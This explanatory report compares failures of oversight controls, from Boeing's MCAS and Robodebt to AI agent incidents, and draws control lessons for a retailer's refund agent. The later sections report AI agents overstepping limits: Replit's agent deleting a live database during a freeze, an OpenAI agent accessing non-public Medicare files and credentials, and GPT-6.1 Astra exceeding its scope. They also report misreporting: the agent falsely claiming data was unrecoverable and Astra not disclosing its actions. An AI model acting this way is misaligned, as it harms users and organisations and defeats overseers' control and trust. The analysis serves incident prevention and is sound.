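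Several people could have stopped the change or limited the damage. Boeing employees questioned the reliance on one sensor, but the company dismissed their concerns. It also failed to share critical changes with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, according to AirlineGeeks' report on the congressional investigation. Boeing replied at the time that the FAA had considered the final configuration. Some FAA staff knew about the expanded system, but the group that decided how much training pilots needed did not.

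Pilots who recognised the problem could use switches to cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia did so with the help of an off-duty pilot, and landed safely. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew did not record in the log that they had used the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the fault still present, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches but could not then move the stabiliser back by hand, and 157 people died in the crash.

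*House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (Axios, 2020) reports a total of 346 deaths. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA.

*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) blames both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's majority party wrote the report, but the company emails they released are strong evidence in themselves. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The examples involved other equipment, but they suggest that sending the change to the FAA's experts might not have been enough.

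There should have been a rule that any change to MCAS's limit went back to everyone who had relied on the old one, including the people who wrote the manuals and planned the training. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA later required data from two sensors, and that the committee accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots. The revised software can activate only once per event, so the limit now covers the total movement.

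### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, made a mistake when installing software but did not deliberately loosen a limit. The firm's router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled them. To prepare for 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the case, reports that a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

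The missed server still had an old function that the new code was supposed to replace. This function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full, but Knight had later moved the counting elsewhere in the software without retesting the function. When trading began, the server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.

Knight Capital traded more than 397 million shares while handling 212 customer orders and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, as City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports. It lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes and came to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

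Staff had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes 97 automated emails that pointed to the error. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading started, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. Those servers then produced the same error as the faulty one, and the losses grew faster.

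Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders once the account exceeded it, and the positions grew to more than a thousand times the limit. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists controls that Knight lacked, including one to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

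Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which also covered its failure to review whether its controls worked (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a far stronger reason to have a stop procedure.

The technicians' mistake also shows why organisations should stop a faulty system before trying to repair it. Restoring an earlier version is itself a change and can make things worse if nobody has tested it. The retailer could have its payment system halt the agent automatically when refunds reach an unusual total, without anyone needing to understand the fault first. The limit could be $3,000 in one hour, which is at least five times the normal amount if the agent makes ten decisions an hour averaging $60 each.

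### Robodebt

For years, Australia's welfare agency checked the income that benefit recipients reported against their tax records. A difference was only a reason to investigate. An employee would usually ask for payslips and work out whether the person owed anything.

From 2015, the scheme that became known as Robodebt removed most of this human work. The software divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, and the agency told recipients to explain any difference. If they did not, or could not find old payslips, the agency could claim a debt based on the average. At the scheme's peak, the agency started about as many checks in a week as it had previously done in a year.

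The average was often wrong because benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and calculate a debt.

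The software did this without any AI. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the annual figure does not contain the information needed for the decision, which employees had obtained by asking questions. When the agency removed those employees, it changed the basis of the decision as well as its cost.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that its use of averages was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet left this advice out. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft. Members of an appeals tribunal also rejected individual debts, but the agency did not challenge these decisions in a higher forum, where a public ruling might have ended the scheme.

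The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million, and a class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. After the commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers for the victims sought to reopen that settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

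In The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*, a later head of the agency says it has learned to test ideas with the public early. Early testing might have revealed how hard it was for people to find old payslips, but it would not have fixed the officials' failure to pass on the legal warnings they already had. The scheme needed legal approval that nobody could leave out of a proposal, and a rule suspending it after repeated successful appeals. A retailer can apply the second rule by sending all successful appeals to someone who has the authority to stop the agent and whose bonus does not depend on the queue.

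### Cigna's PxDx

Unlike Robodebt, Cigna's process kept people in the final step. Its PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one for which the company accepts the test or procedure. If it isn't, the claim can go to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Company records showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

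Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it covered common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments and helped pay doctors faster. The company added that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

The last point is true, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. Simple matching also doesn't explain why a doctor signs. The signature adds nothing if the code settles the matter, and 1.2 seconds is too short if the decision needs medical judgment. Cigna could argue that fully reviewing every inexpensive claim would cost more than it saved. The cost rule can support that argument, but then the company should tell the patient that the decision came from a rule and make it easy to appeal.

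The doctors could have stopped a wrong denial by opening the file, but the batch process gave them little reason to. Patients could appeal, but ProPublica found an internal estimate that only about 5% would do so. The harm to patients is unclear because nobody has published a review of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The case is weak evidence of automation bias because the doctors may have followed a company process without forming any view of the claims.

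Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna's denials were wrong.

Cigna's process had no way to show that doctors had actually reviewed the cases. An insurer could plant incorrect denials in the batches and investigate any reviewer who signs them all. A minimum time per case would be less useful, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

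### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The freeze existed only in Lemkin's messages to the agent, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Replit could have enforced the freeze, but Lemkin had no simple way to do so because the product did not sufficiently separate the agent's test area from the live data.

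The agent also told the user that he could not restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it. The lasting harm was therefore small, but a user who had believed the agent might have given up on recoverable records. An organisation should assess the damage from its own logs and backups instead of relying on the agent's account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore a project from a backup, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had still ignored the freeze. The planning mode lets users block code changes with a setting, which Lemkin had tried to do with written instructions.

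Most of the evidence comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad, and no outside body investigated. But the two men agreed on the central fact, even though it embarrassed Replit.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes similar reports from a year later, in which multiple developers said GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases without authorisation. An AI system wrote this summary of the news coverage, so it is useful mainly as a lead. It does not establish what permissions the developers had given the model, which an investigator would need to know first.

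### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent caused trouble for an organisation that, unlike Replit's customer, had not chosen to use it. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had difficulty finding the information, it went beyond what was publicly available on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

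The task authorised research but not access to non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records, and Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that handle personal claims. OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian government organisations.

Emails later tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

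| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check |
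| 15 September | They confirm the problem and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent accessed it. Apparently nobody noticed the access for about the first 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to notify the agency, which took five days to respond. A faster daily check would have saved only a day or two, whereas monitoring during the training run might have saved nearly three months.

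Services Australia had no authority over OpenAI's agent, but it could have detected the agent's access to its own system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to examine why government systems had not detected it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

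Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, but had learned that it was better to notify them even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI now promises immediate notice, regular updates and more monitoring of new models in training. The company had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

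Early notices can be wrong. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company later said the model had. Eight days after the email, officials repeated the mistaken assurance in a briefing for their minister and rated the incident "low impact". A first notice should therefore state what the sender has not yet checked, and any correction should reach everyone who received the original. Services Australia also needed a more reliable route for urgent reports than an inbox staff checked once a day.

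The Australian government commissioned a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered reporting duties, escalation between agencies and the duties of AI companies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI for an account of what its model did.

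One recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Albanese went further, saying that AI companies would have to report such incidents under legislation planned for 2027 (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose them. Under EU rules, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI took about twice the 15-day limit to notify Services Australia, though it is unclear whether the EU rules would have covered this incident.

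### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

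The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, an improvement that customers would probably have liked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An agent can treat a missing approval as an obstacle, just like a missing password, so a test that rewards only finished tasks may favour the version that proceeds without approval.

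OpenAI's decision contrasts with its 2025 decision to release a GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. This time the tests covered the behaviour that went wrong, and someone with authority acted on the result. But the company has not published how often the model exceeded its scope, how that compared with its predecessor, or what result would have been acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell whether there was a fixed standard or, if there was, how far the release fell short of it.

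The problem delayed a product and took work to diagnose. A customer using a new version like this could have had more unauthorised actions even if its automation policy had not changed. Before accepting such a version, the retailer should give the agent tasks it can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and count how often it stops.

A separate incident shows that a company also has to act quickly on an alarm. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That delay was longer than Knight Capital's entire trading disaster, which took 45 minutes. An alarm should automatically suspend any agent that can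 do serious harm within minutes, and people can decide afterwards whether to restart it.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the missing control that mattered most in each case. This is partly a judgement, since most of the failures involved several weaknesses.

| Case | AI? | What went wrong | Most important missing control | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | No | A higher limit kept its old hazard assessment | Full review of the change | Official investigations and company documents |
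| Knight Capital | No | Faulty deployment | Automatic halt and a stop procedure | Regulator's order |
| Robodebt | No | The agency removed human checks | Legal approval and escalation of warnings | Public inquiry |
| PxDx | No, according to Cigna | Doctors signed denials in batches | Proof that the review was real | News investigation, disputed by the company |
| Replit | Yes | The agent acted during a freeze | Enforced permissions | Posts by the user and the chief executive |
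| Medicare portal | Yes | Research extended to non-public files | Restricted access and live monitoring | OpenAI's account and government emails |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | The model exceeded its scope in tests | None known; OpenAI withheld the model | Newspaper interview with OpenAI |

The cases without AI are the best documented, because investigators could compel evidence and had years to examine it. Most of what is known about the AI cases comes from the companies and users involved. Boeing and Robodebt therefore offer better evidence on how organisations handle warnings, even though their technology was simpler.

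In both of those cases, and at Knight, warnings had reached someone inside the organisation before the worst harm. More monitoring would have helped little unless the warnings went to someone who had to act on them. In the Medicare case, by contrast, apparently nobody knew of the problem for nearly two months.

None of the cases documents a threshold that drifted in small steps. The limit on MCAS rose in one large jump, and Robodebt removed the human checks in a single redesign. Gradual drift could still be common or harmful. If a retailer's error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, there may never be an event dramatic enough to prompt an investigation.

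### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

Investigators studied the crew's recovery on the Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 only because the same aircraft crashed the next day, killing 189 people. Otherwise, the public would probably never have learned of the earlier flight. Other crews, companies and agencies may have stopped similar failures without leaving any public record.

Investigating only failures makes it easy to overestimate the importance of a missing control. Suppose that 15 of 20 investigated failures occurred in organisations without a tested stop procedure. If 75% of all comparable organisations also lack one, the figure is no evidence that stop procedures prevent failures. If only 20% lack one, organisations without a procedure fail 12 times as often as the others. The 20 investigations would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining organisations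 that did not fail as well.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only when it searched old runs after a different failure. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age. A company that never searched would know of fewer incidents and might appear safer.

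Even with a complete list of incidents, a useful incident rate would count only the runs in which the agent had the opportunity to exceed its authority. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Dividing the incidents by all of them would give a tiny rate, but many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system.

Mandatory reporting of the kind Australia plans would reveal more failures, but not how many times an agent stopped correctly. The retailer can collect both figures itself. If its payment system logs every refund attempt above the agent's limit, including those it blocks, the retailer can compare the number of attempts with the number of cases in which the agent should have asked for approval. Ten attempts in 2,000 such cases would be a failure rate of 0.5%, and if the system blocked all ten, the retailer would lose no money on them.
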